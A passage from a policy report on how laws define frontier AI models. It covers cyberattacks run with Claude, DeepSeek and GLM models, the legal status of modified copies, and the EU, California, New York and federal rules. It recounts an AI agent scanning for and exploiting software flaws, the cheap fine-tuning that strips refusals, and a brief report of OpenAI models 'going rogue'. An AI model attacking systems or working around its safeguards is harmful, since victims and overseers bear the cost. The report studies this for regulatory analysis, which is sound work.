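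A broader frontier definition would not have prevented these thefts. The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which Anthropic had tested but whose safeguards failed. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute would probably have covered these models already. Anthropic found no cyberattacks that used Fable or Mythos, its most capable models.

### Attacks with open-weight models

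Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied an attack system based on DeepSeek. A Chinese-speaking hacker had connected DeepSeek to Hermes Agent, an open-source scaffold, and sent it instructions through the messaging app Telegram. While carrying out one of these instructions, the agent started a file server in the hacker's home directory. This made its logs, tools and target lists publicly visible, which allowed Unit 42 to study the system closely.

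In one session in May 2026, the agent picked a known flaw in the program Langflow, downloaded published attack code, and found 84 copies of the program online. The attack failed because the one vulnerable target did not have the settings it required. The agent then compared ten families of software and switched to n8n, a far more widely used program. It checked about 40 machines and found three with vulnerable versions, but the attack needed a web form that worked without a login, and none of the three had one.

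The hacker had more success attacking by hand, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 argues that the agent came close, because it would have got into targets with weaker default settings. That may be right, and the agent did in minutes what Unit 42 estimates would take a person hundreds of hours. But all of the confirmed damage came from the manual attacks, so the case is better evidence of what hackers are attempting than of harm done by an AI agent.

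The case is also weaker evidence about open weights than it first appears, because the hacker used DeepSeek's own hosted service. Although DeepSeek publishes its weights, it could have refused these requests or closed the account. OpenAI did both with an account it believes belonged to the same campaign.

TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, has made the broadest claim about open models. According to NDTV, the firm said Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using DeepSeek and other open models for routine work. TeamT5 has scripts and logs from some of these operations, but it cannot always identify the model. A before-and-after comparison also cannot show how much of the increase came from AI rather than from new orders or more staff.

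TeamT5 had recorded no incident with the much stronger Kimi K3, which it believes costs too much for hackers to run. It says they prefer DeepSeek because it is cheap and refuses few requests. A definition that selects the most capable models would therefore focus on models these hackers don't yet use. But cost may not remain a barrier. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports on attackers whose agent takes over AI models left exposed online, so that the victims pay for the computing.

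### Why investigators often cannot identify the model

A break-in leaves traces on the victim's machines, but any AI model the attacker uses runs somewhere else. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu describes a ransomware attack on UK schools that the security firm Bitdefender investigated. The attacker retried failed commands after 40 to 101 seconds, whether the new version changed one detail or was a complete rewrite. A person would probably have needed longer for a rewrite, so Bitdefender suspects that a model handled the retries while a human chose the next task.

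The investigators never had access to the attacker's computer, so they could not tell which model was involved, whether it ran locally, or whether someone was copying text between a chatbot and the school's network. Without knowing which model it was, we cannot tell whether a frontier definition would have covered it.

The same difficulty affects much larger incidents. *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports the theft of more than 50,000 passwords, keys and similar secrets from over 400 organisations, including Harvard University and the investment firm SoftBank. "AI-powered" could mean that the attackers had altered a model, built software around one or just asked a chatbot for code.

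Criminal chatbots are even harder to assess. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) noted that sellers on the dark web were advertising tools that supposedly found software flaws automatically, but it was unclear whether the tools relied on open models. The advertisements are also poor evidence that the tools worked.

The public record of misuse is biased towards hosted models. Anthropic could study 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 because it held their conversations. It found that high-risk attackers now differ from the rest in how well they orchestrate AI, and no longer in technical skill. Nobody has comparable records for people who run models on their own machines, so the public record probably understates the misuse of open-weight models, and there is no good way to estimate by how much.

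### The marginal-risk test

Many of these criminals might have managed without AI. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask how much open models add to the risk that already existed, which they call marginal risk. Their test has six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
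4. Look for evidence that open models raise the risk above that level.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the increase.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The result depends on what the model is compared with. An open model may add a lot of risk compared with web search but little compared with a closed model whose safeguards are easy to get around. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six.

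Kapoor and colleagues then applied the test themselves to sexual images made without consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop before open models existed, and by 2020 a bot on Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. The main defence was removing images from large platforms. Open models made things worse because someone with no skill could now use a version fine-tuned to depict a specific person and easily get around any safeguards. They judged the marginal risk considerable.

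On the fifth step, they thought it was too late to stop the spread of the general models, some of which run on a phone, but feasible to crack down on variants made for abuse. The figures from Hawkins and colleagues support this. Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded "Celebrity" models to Civitai, 1,397 had uploaded only one. The rest had uploaded about 96% of the models, including 975 from a single user. Banning the most active uploaders would remove much of that site's supply, although they could move to another site.

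Kapoor and colleagues' second example was the automated discovery of software flaws, for which they judged the marginal risk low. Attackers already had tools for this, the researchers knew of no criminals who had successfully used an open model for it, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. The researchers said this judgment assumed no dramatic change in the balance between attack and defence as models improved.

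That 2024 finding is now out of date, at least for what the models can do. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that researchers at Epoch AI used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from a visitor's computer through a flaw in Firefox. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model (*Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, AsiaOne, 2026).

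Step four also covers criminals, for whom the evidence has changed less. The hacker in Unit 42's case relied on flaws that others had already published, and Bitdefender found nothing new in the tools used against the schools. In both cases AI mainly saved labour. This adds to the risk because it lets one person attack many more targets, but it is a different threat from the discovery of unknown flaws. Kapoor and colleagues warn against treating such threats as one.

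Open models have also helped defenders. Shen (2026), in *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to contain an attack by OpenAI models in July 2026. On present evidence, the marginal risk from open models in cybersecurity is no longer low, but nobody has measured how much of the recent rise in attacks is due to them.

The test is designed for known threats, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, and does not weigh risks against the benefits of openness. It also assesses risk only at the time it is applied, so a regulator who had exempted open models in 2024 because they added little to the risk of hacking would have had to repeat the analysis by 2026.

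### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

No one has publicly established that a foundation model has led to a mass-casualty attack. The nearest evidence comes from requests to a hosted model. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a user who asked Claude to help write a grant application for research that would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Claude's safeguards blocked the request, which may have come from a scientist who meant no harm. Anthropic knows about the request only because the user asked a model on its servers.

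Lambert, who writes about open models, argues that the lack of a disaster counts against some confident predictions. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, one prominent commentator warned that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of it. Lambert considers GLM-5.3 about as capable as Mythos, and more than a month after its release found little public evidence that much had changed. At the end of October, after a wave of serious software flaws came to light, Lambert largely stood by this view but admitted to being nervous about it.

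Lambert's argument has some merit for cyberattacks, because if open weights at this level quickly caused important systems to collapse, there should have been some sign of it by now. But three months is a short time, and the argument provides very little evidence about biological weapons, since an attacker would still need materials, laboratory skill and months of work after getting any help from a model.

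A short quiet period rules out little, for the same reason that a short run of failed test attempts does. If attacks of some kind happen at random, at a steady average rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT), and the highest rate still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is about:

r = 3 / T

GLM-5.3's weights have been available for about three months, so T is 0.25 and r is 12, which means the record so far is compatible with an average of one attack a month. For attacks that kill thousands of people, even one every ten years would be intolerable, and ruling out that rate would take 30 years without an attack. The rate is also unlikely to stay steady as models improve, so years without an attack while models are weaker are poor evidence about the risk from stronger ones.

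## Do present laws follow a model after release?

Present laws only partly follow a model after release. In the European Union, developers must keep assessing their most capable models throughout the models' life, and regulators can add other models to that group after release. In California, later training counts towards the law's compute threshold, but the law may leave nobody responsible for the resulting model. Neither jurisdiction's compute test accounts for new tools, longer running time on a task, or the low-compute fine-tuning that removes refusals.

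Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, warn that rules on a model's original developer can become ineffective when other companies modify the model. Most of the measures below still focus on the original developer. The table gives each measure's status in early December 2026.

| Measure | Main test | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
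| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California's since March 2026 | Enacted |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California's | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | More than 10^26 FLOP | Bill in the US House of Representatives |
| US federal review of new frontier models | Unpublished | Voluntary |

### The European presumption of systemic risk

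The EU's 2024 AI Act has two tiers of rules for "general-purpose AI models", its term for roughly what this report calls foundation models. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces both tiers. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

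A model normally enters the lower tier if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider, the company that puts it on the market, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which make up the upper tier, must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the lower tier's duties but none of the upper tier's.

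A model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses this threshold or the provider learns that it will, which can happen before training ends.

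The provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model is not among the most advanced, for example with benchmark results. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the upper-tier duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. The case becomes harder to make the further the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission will not exempt a model because of its safeguards. If Company A argued that Model M is safe because it refuses harmful requests, the Commission would answer that the risk still exists and that refusals are one way of managing it. This approach avoids a serious weakness of definitions based on evaluation results, which can exempt a capable model because its refusals held up during testing.

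A successful rebuttal is also provisional. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that they were wrong or incomplete, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. The rule is sensible, but it works only if the provider finds out about the change or error, and Company A might never hear what someone has done with a downloaded copy of M.

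### Adding a model after release

Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once the model is on the market or in use.

The Commission can therefore designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training took less than 10^25 FLOP. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on the Act. To designate a model, it must conclude that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, number of users and access to tools. The provider's extra duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

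Designation comes closest of any mechanism in present law to covering models that become dangerous after release. The Commission can consider tools that someone connected to a model after release, which a FLOP count does not reflect. But it has to notice the change, investigate it and decide to act, and by then anyone may have copied the weights.

The European Commission also expects the standard for high-impact capabilities to change as capabilities increase. Suppose a small model is not subject to the upper tier's rules in 2026, and in 2028 someone fine-tunes it until it can help a novice make a biological weapon. By then, the leading models may be far better at almost everything. The small model would be dangerous without matching the most advanced models, so the Commission would have to rely on the model's "impact" and make that case before any harm had occurred.

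Work on designation may also be moving slowly. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) cites an internal note in which the Commission prioritized reviewing the compute threshold in 2026 and gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

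### When a modifier becomes a provider

The original provider remains responsible for its own later changes. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the main pre-training run and includes anything the provider does to the model afterwards. The provider of an upper-tier model must assess and reduce the model's risks throughout that lifecycle.

A separate test applies when another company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that used more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, points out that this test never applies to the original provider.

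Sometimes the modifier cannot know or estimate how much computing the original took. The guidelines then replace the threshold with a fixed figure:

- If the original model has systemic risk, the figure is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24.
- If it does not, the figure is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

Someone who becomes a provider by modifying a lower-tier model has to document only the modification. Someone who becomes a provider by modifying an upper-tier model takes on the upper tier's duties, including notifying the Commission, because the guidelines presume that the new version also has high-impact capabilities.

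The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of new data takes more computing for a larger model, so a fixed threshold would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. But a relative threshold rises with the computing used to train the original model. Someone could add 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP to a model trained with 5 × 10^26 without reaching one third, although the same computing would be enough to train a new frontier model by California's definition.

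The European Commission accepts that few modifiers will reach the one-third threshold at present. Heim and Koessler gave 1% as a typical figure for fine-tuning. For Model M, one third is 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 90,000 times the compute that $200 would buy an attacker who wanted to remove its refusals.

However, the one-third figure is only an indication. A modification that used little compute but removed a model's safeguards could significantly change its systemic risk, and the guidelines allow case-by-case decisions. But in its published answers to common questions, the European Commission says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. A small company that read this would reasonably conclude that it had no provider's duties, however its fine-tuning changed the model.

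Contracts can settle some of the uncertainty. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests that a licence could state that anyone who releases a modified model under their own name becomes its provider. It also warns that such extra terms could make an open-source developer lose its exemptions, which depend on letting people modify the model freely. A contract will not stop criminals, and the provider rules do not apply to someone who modifies a model for private use, because that person does not put it on the market.

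### Merging and distillation under the guidelines

Under an annex to the guidelines, if a developer merges models or starts from existing weights, the computing that produced those weights counts towards the 10^25 threshold. The guidelines are less clear on whether the person who merged the models becomes the provider, because the one-third test measures only the computing used for the modification.

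The rules treat distillation more generously. The student model's developer has to count the computing used to generate private training data, but not the computing used to train the teacher model. Generating the data usually takes very little computing. A teacher with a trillion parameters would use about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.2% of 10^25, to write 10 billion tokens, assuming the standard estimate of two operations per parameter for each token.

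### Model M in the European Union

Company A trained Model M with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, eight times the European threshold. M is therefore in the upper tier from the start, even though it passed its initial evaluation. Company A gets no exemption for publishing the weights.

Companies B and C each used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning, or 19% of M's original compute. C's share is 16% if it is measured against the total compute used to make B's version. Both companies therefore stay below one third. Together they added 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 37.5% of the original. A single company that did all of this work would become a provider, but the guidelines have no rule for adding up the work of separate modifiers.

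Each modifier also used more than 10^25 FLOP. If B had used the same amount of compute to train a new model, the Act's presumption of systemic risk would have applied. B avoids that presumption because it started from a model that was already more powerful.

The result changes if Company A keeps M's training compute secret and B cannot estimate it. B's threshold then falls to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and B used more than four times that much. B would become a provider with the full upper-tier duties because it knew less about the model it was modifying. This may be a reasonable default when the original compute is unknown, but it gives modifiers a good reason to estimate it.

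If B and C are not providers, only Company A has provider duties. The Commission justifies the one-third test partly by saying that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. This implies that A should consider smaller modifications in its own assessment. A can try to do this before release by fine-tuning M as an attacker would. Once people have downloaded the weights, A can update its assessment of B's and C's versions but cannot change those versions.

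### The same chain at a tenth of the size

The European rules cover Model M mainly because it started well above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose Company A had instead trained a smaller model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and B and C had each added 1.5 × 10^24. The original model would be below the threshold, and neither modification would reach one third of the original's training compute, but the final model would have taken 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total.

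The Commission considered a rule for this situation in its draft guidelines of April 2025, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. Under the draft, anyone whose modifications took a model without systemic risk past the threshold of 10^25 FLOP could become subject to the upper tier if they knew, or could be expected to know, that the cumulative total exceeded it. Company C would probably have met that test.

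The final guidelines' section on modifiers has no such clause. The Act still presumes that any general-purpose model whose cumulative compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, so C's version arguably belongs in the upper tier. But C is not its provider under the one-third test, and A never trained a model above the threshold. The Commission could argue that C significantly changed the model's capabilities, which would make C a provider regardless of how much compute it used. Until it does, the model appears to be one with systemic risk that no provider is required to manage.

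The estimates add more uncertainty because the guidelines accept an error of up to 30% either way. A company that reported 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP might have used anywhere from about 8 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25.

### What California's SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), DLA Piper expected the act to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States.

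SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

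The duties depend on the developer's size, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, explains:

| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer (revenue above $500 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
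| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes |

The revenue figure is for the previous calendar year and includes affiliated companies. For a smaller developer, the basic facts include the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not any test for dangerous capabilities.

The law partly accounts for what other people may do with a model. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify, copy or combine with other software, and its definition of catastrophic risk covers deployment. A large developer that publishes the weights of a frontier model should therefore consider foreseeable modifications in its framework. The law excludes harm from a model combined with other software only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. These provisions help only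 when the original model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

An earlier version of the bill covered foundation models below the compute threshold and let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators removed both provisions, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law encourages developers of smaller foundation models to report critical safety incidents but does not require them to.

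### Is Company C a "frontier developer"?

Model M and B's version are both below California's threshold, so A and B have no duties for them under SB 53. C's version, at 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, is above the threshold. Whether C has any duties depends on two definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces in full.

Subdivision (i) defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training used more than 10^26 operations. The total must count operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". It is not obvious who "the developer" is when three companies have worked on a model.

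| Computing that counts | Total FLOP | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| A's training and both rounds of fine-tuning | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| A's training and C's fine-tuning, without B's | 9.5 × 10^25 | No |
| C's fine-tuning alone | 1.5 × 10^25 | No |

The first total fits the text best because the threshold concerns how much computing went into the model, regardless of who supplied it. The list of what the total "shall include" is also a minimum, so it does not exclude B's work. C's version is therefore probably a frontier model.

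Subdivision (h) defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use" to train it must also be enough to meet the specifications in subdivision (i). C used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 15% of the threshold, so on the ordinary meaning of the words, C is not a frontier developer.

The opposing argument is reasonable. Subdivision (h) refers to the specifications in (i), which include the rule that earlier training counts. A court could read the two together and conclude that C "used" all the computing that went into the weights it started from. This reading also suits the law's purpose, because otherwise the legislature would have defined C's version as a frontier model but left it without a frontier developer.

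Even on the narrower reading, the counting rule has a purpose, because it would cover a company that trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and later added 2 × 10^25 itself. The broader reading makes the words about what "the person has used" nearly redundant, since anyone who trained a frontier model would already qualify. Those words may be meant to cover unfinished training runs, which would explain "intends to use". On balance, the wording favours C, though a court might disagree.

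The same weights could therefore have a different legal status depending on who trained them. If Company A had done both rounds of fine-tuning itself, it would clearly be a frontier developer. SB 53 also adds up revenue across affiliated companies but has no such rule for computing power, which might tempt a developer to split a training run among its subsidiaries.

Even if C is a frontier developer, SB 53 would impose few duties on it unless its revenue exceeded $500 million. With less revenue, C would have to publish basic facts about its model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would not have to check whether its fine-tuning had given the model a dangerous ability.

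| Company | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| A | Upper-tier provider, unless it rebuts the presumption | Not covered |
| B | Not a provider under the one-third test; a provider if it cannot estimate M's compute | Not covered |
| C | Same as B | Trained a frontier model, but probably not a frontier developer |

### New York, Illinois and the lost distillation clause

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* reports that New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models and had a minimum computing cost of $100 million. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language.

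Under the present definition, a student model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train falls well below the threshold, even if its teacher took more than 10^26. Dropping the clause made the law simpler and more uniform across states, but it also removed the only provision in these laws that addressed distillation, a cheap and common way to pass a frontier model's abilities to another model.

Illinois SB 315 also matches California's definition, according to the Center for Data Innovation. All three states therefore use the same threshold, and courts in New York and Illinois may face the same ambiguity as California courts when classifying a company like C.

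### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would create federal rules. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and counts later modifications much as California does. It has three tiers, and each higher tier also carries the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Financial test, over the previous 36 months | Main added duties |
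|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published risk framework and yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

The bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the specifications. It omits California's phrase about what the person has used, so Company C would find it harder to argue that only its own 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP should count, although the bill does not explicitly settle the point.

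It is also more explicit about changes in how a developer releases a model. Publishing the weights, allowing a new kind of fine-tuning or adding a feature can each be a "substantial modification" if it calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. In that case the developer would have to publish a new transparency report, even if it had already published one for a hosted version of the same model. The rule applies to the developer's own decisions, not to what other people do with the weights afterwards.

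The bill's strongest power is the emergency order. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final order after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Each violation would cost up to $10 million a day.

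These emergency orders could apply to a model after release, but only if it meets the compute test. If Company A discovered that Model M itself was dangerous, no order could cover the model, because its 8 × 10^25 FLOP is too little to meet the definition. If C counts as a frontier developer, an order could stop C from distributing its version, but it would not delete existing copies.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers covering independent audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the statutes the bill targets. If the bill passed, an error in the federal definition would matter more because states would have less room to correct it.

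### The voluntary federal review

The Trump administration also has a voluntary process for reviewing the safety of new frontier models. In *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, Hess (2026) reported in August that the process exempts open-weight models from US companies and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

If the report is correct, the review leaves out the American models that strangers can most easily alter. An American Company A would be able to publish Model M without a federal review, even though a review can affect every copy only before release. Since the framework is not public, outsiders cannot check how far the exemption extends or why it exists.

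### Evidence on the 10^26 threshold

The 10^26 figure entered federal policy in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it. According to the Center for Data Innovation, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach it, in February 2025. The centre sees no strong technical basis for the figure.

The best new evidence is Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026, even some record-setting ones, used less than 10^26 operations. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, quotes Kaplan as adding that many used "considerably less" and reports a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply in the thread points out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, because the statement covers only "most" models.

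The threshold can miss highly capable models on the day of their release, before anyone has modified them. If even one Claude model were trained with more than 10^26 operations, Anthropic would be a frontier developer in California. But SB 53's framework and transparency reports cover only a company's frontier models, so the law would not require either for a Claude model below the threshold. Anthropic may publish the same information voluntarily, but a less careful developer could choose not to.

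If public estimates for Claude were too high, regulators cannot safely rely on such estimates to check which other companies have crossed the threshold, and forecasts based on them may overstate how many models will qualify.

Those forecasts are the main argument for raising thresholds. The Center for Data Innovation cites projections by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch AI concludes that compute-based rules must either accommodate a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. A 10^26 threshold may soon cover many ordinary models and still miss efficient ones that are more dangerous.

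In Europe, most of the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on local firms, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. By April 2026, experts and governments had urged an update but the European Commission had not committed to one, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The EU amended other parts of the AI Act in 2026, but the threshold was still 10^25 in the text as of 27 July, as shown in the Commission's *Article 51*.

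The Commission can raise or lower its threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but only the legislature can adopt them. The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise the threshold by regulation, but not lower it. The official would have to aim for a threshold that covers the models that present catastrophic risk and no others. If efficient training made models below 10^26 dangerous, only Congress could lower the threshold.

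Lowering California's threshold to 10^25, the figure Anthropic recommends, would change the result for every company in the example. Model M would be a frontier model at release. B and C would each have used enough computing of their own to qualify as frontier developers, even on the narrow reading of subdivision (h). But B and C used an unusually large amount of computing for modifiers, and someone who only removed M's refusals would use far less than any threshold lawmakers have proposed.

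## How could a definition bring a released model back into scope?

Lowering a compute threshold brings more models under the law at release, but does little about a model that becomes dangerous later through cheap changes. Six other kinds of wording might do better. Some come from American measures that a president revoked or a governor vetoed, and two draw on chemicals law.

### Models that someone could easily modify

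President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (October 2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by what it could be modified to do. The model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters. It also had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or be one that "could be easily modified" to do so. One example was making it much easier for non-experts to produce a biological weapon. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

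Under that wording, a company could not rely on refusals that a stranger can remove for less than $200. But "easily" has no fixed meaning. Company B's fine-tuning of Model M cost about $10.5 million, which a government could afford but a lone amateur could not. The size condition also left out every small model, such as the seven-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, however easy it was to modify.

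In practice, a temporary definition based on training compute decided who had to report, not the words about modification. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, this definition applied until the Department of Commerce wrote a detailed one. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Company A would not have had to report Model M. A new order rescinded the original in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

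The June version of California's frontier model bill, SB 1047, made a model's dangerous potential easier to test. Under that version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), a dangerous capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to demonstrate it. OpenAI's researchers later did something similar when they tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could.

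The June text did not specify how much the experts could spend. With enough money, they could make almost any capable model dangerous, so the definition would cover nearly all of them. A spending limit would address this problem. A $200 limit would mostly test what a model can do without its refusals, while a $1 million limit would also test what a well-funded group could add.

Legislators also tried to narrow the bill by counting only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) pointed out that, under this limit, the bill might not cover a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its maker could have used a knife instead. The committee replaced this limit with a narrower exclusion for information that is already public.

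### Altered copies and added software

The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed in August 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million. It also covered their "derivatives", including unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies modified without fine-tuning. The bill required the original developer to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Before release, the developer would therefore have had to consider scaffolds that other people might build around the model.

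The bill set a threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $10 million for fine-tuned copies. The table applies Heim and Koessler's prices to that threshold.

| Computing used to fine-tune a covered model | Approximate cost | Status on a literal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP | Under $10 million | Neither a derivative nor a new covered model |
| From 1.4 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP | $10 million to $21 million | Derivative, for which the original developer must plan |
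| 3 × 10^25 FLOP or more | $21 million or more | New covered model, for which the fine-tuner is responsible |

The first row looks like a drafting mistake. The committee's June version had no minimum cost for derivatives, so it included cheap fine-tuning. In the final text, the $10 million condition appears in both definitions, so a copy with its refusals removed for $200 meets neither. Other provisions would have limited the damage. The developer's tests had to assess the risks of every kind of modification, including removing safeguards, and a court could still find that the original model had "materially enabled" the harm.

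Even without that mistake, the threshold was a poor guide to when a model's behaviour changes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited OpenAI's advice that fine-tuning starts to change a model after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at about 200,000 tokens. That is one part in 65 million of the 13 trillion tokens used to train GPT-4, according to a leaked estimate the committee also cited. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against fine-tuning that used nearly a third of the original compute.

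Business groups thought the duty went too far. The California Chamber of Commerce, quoted by the committee, argued that responsibility should rest with the user who intends harm, since a developer cannot foresee every use. The final bill partly met this objection by excluding harm from combined software if the covered model made no material contribution, and by requiring a shutdown capability only for copies under the developer's control. The duty seems fair for predictable changes such as removing refusals, which a developer can test itself. It is harder to defend when a stranger spends $20 million training the model on data the developer has never seen. Responsibility could instead pass to whoever adds a dangerous capability, however little compute that takes.

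Rules on derivatives also need to specify whose copies they cover. An earlier text exempted derivatives from most duties without requiring that they belong to someone else. The committee noticed that a developer could have copied its own model to different machines and claimed the exemption.

None of this would have applied to Model M. A derivative had to come from a covered model, and M was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Company C's version used more than that, but at Heim and Koessler's prices its training cost only about $77 million in total.

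### Models that perform as well as a large one

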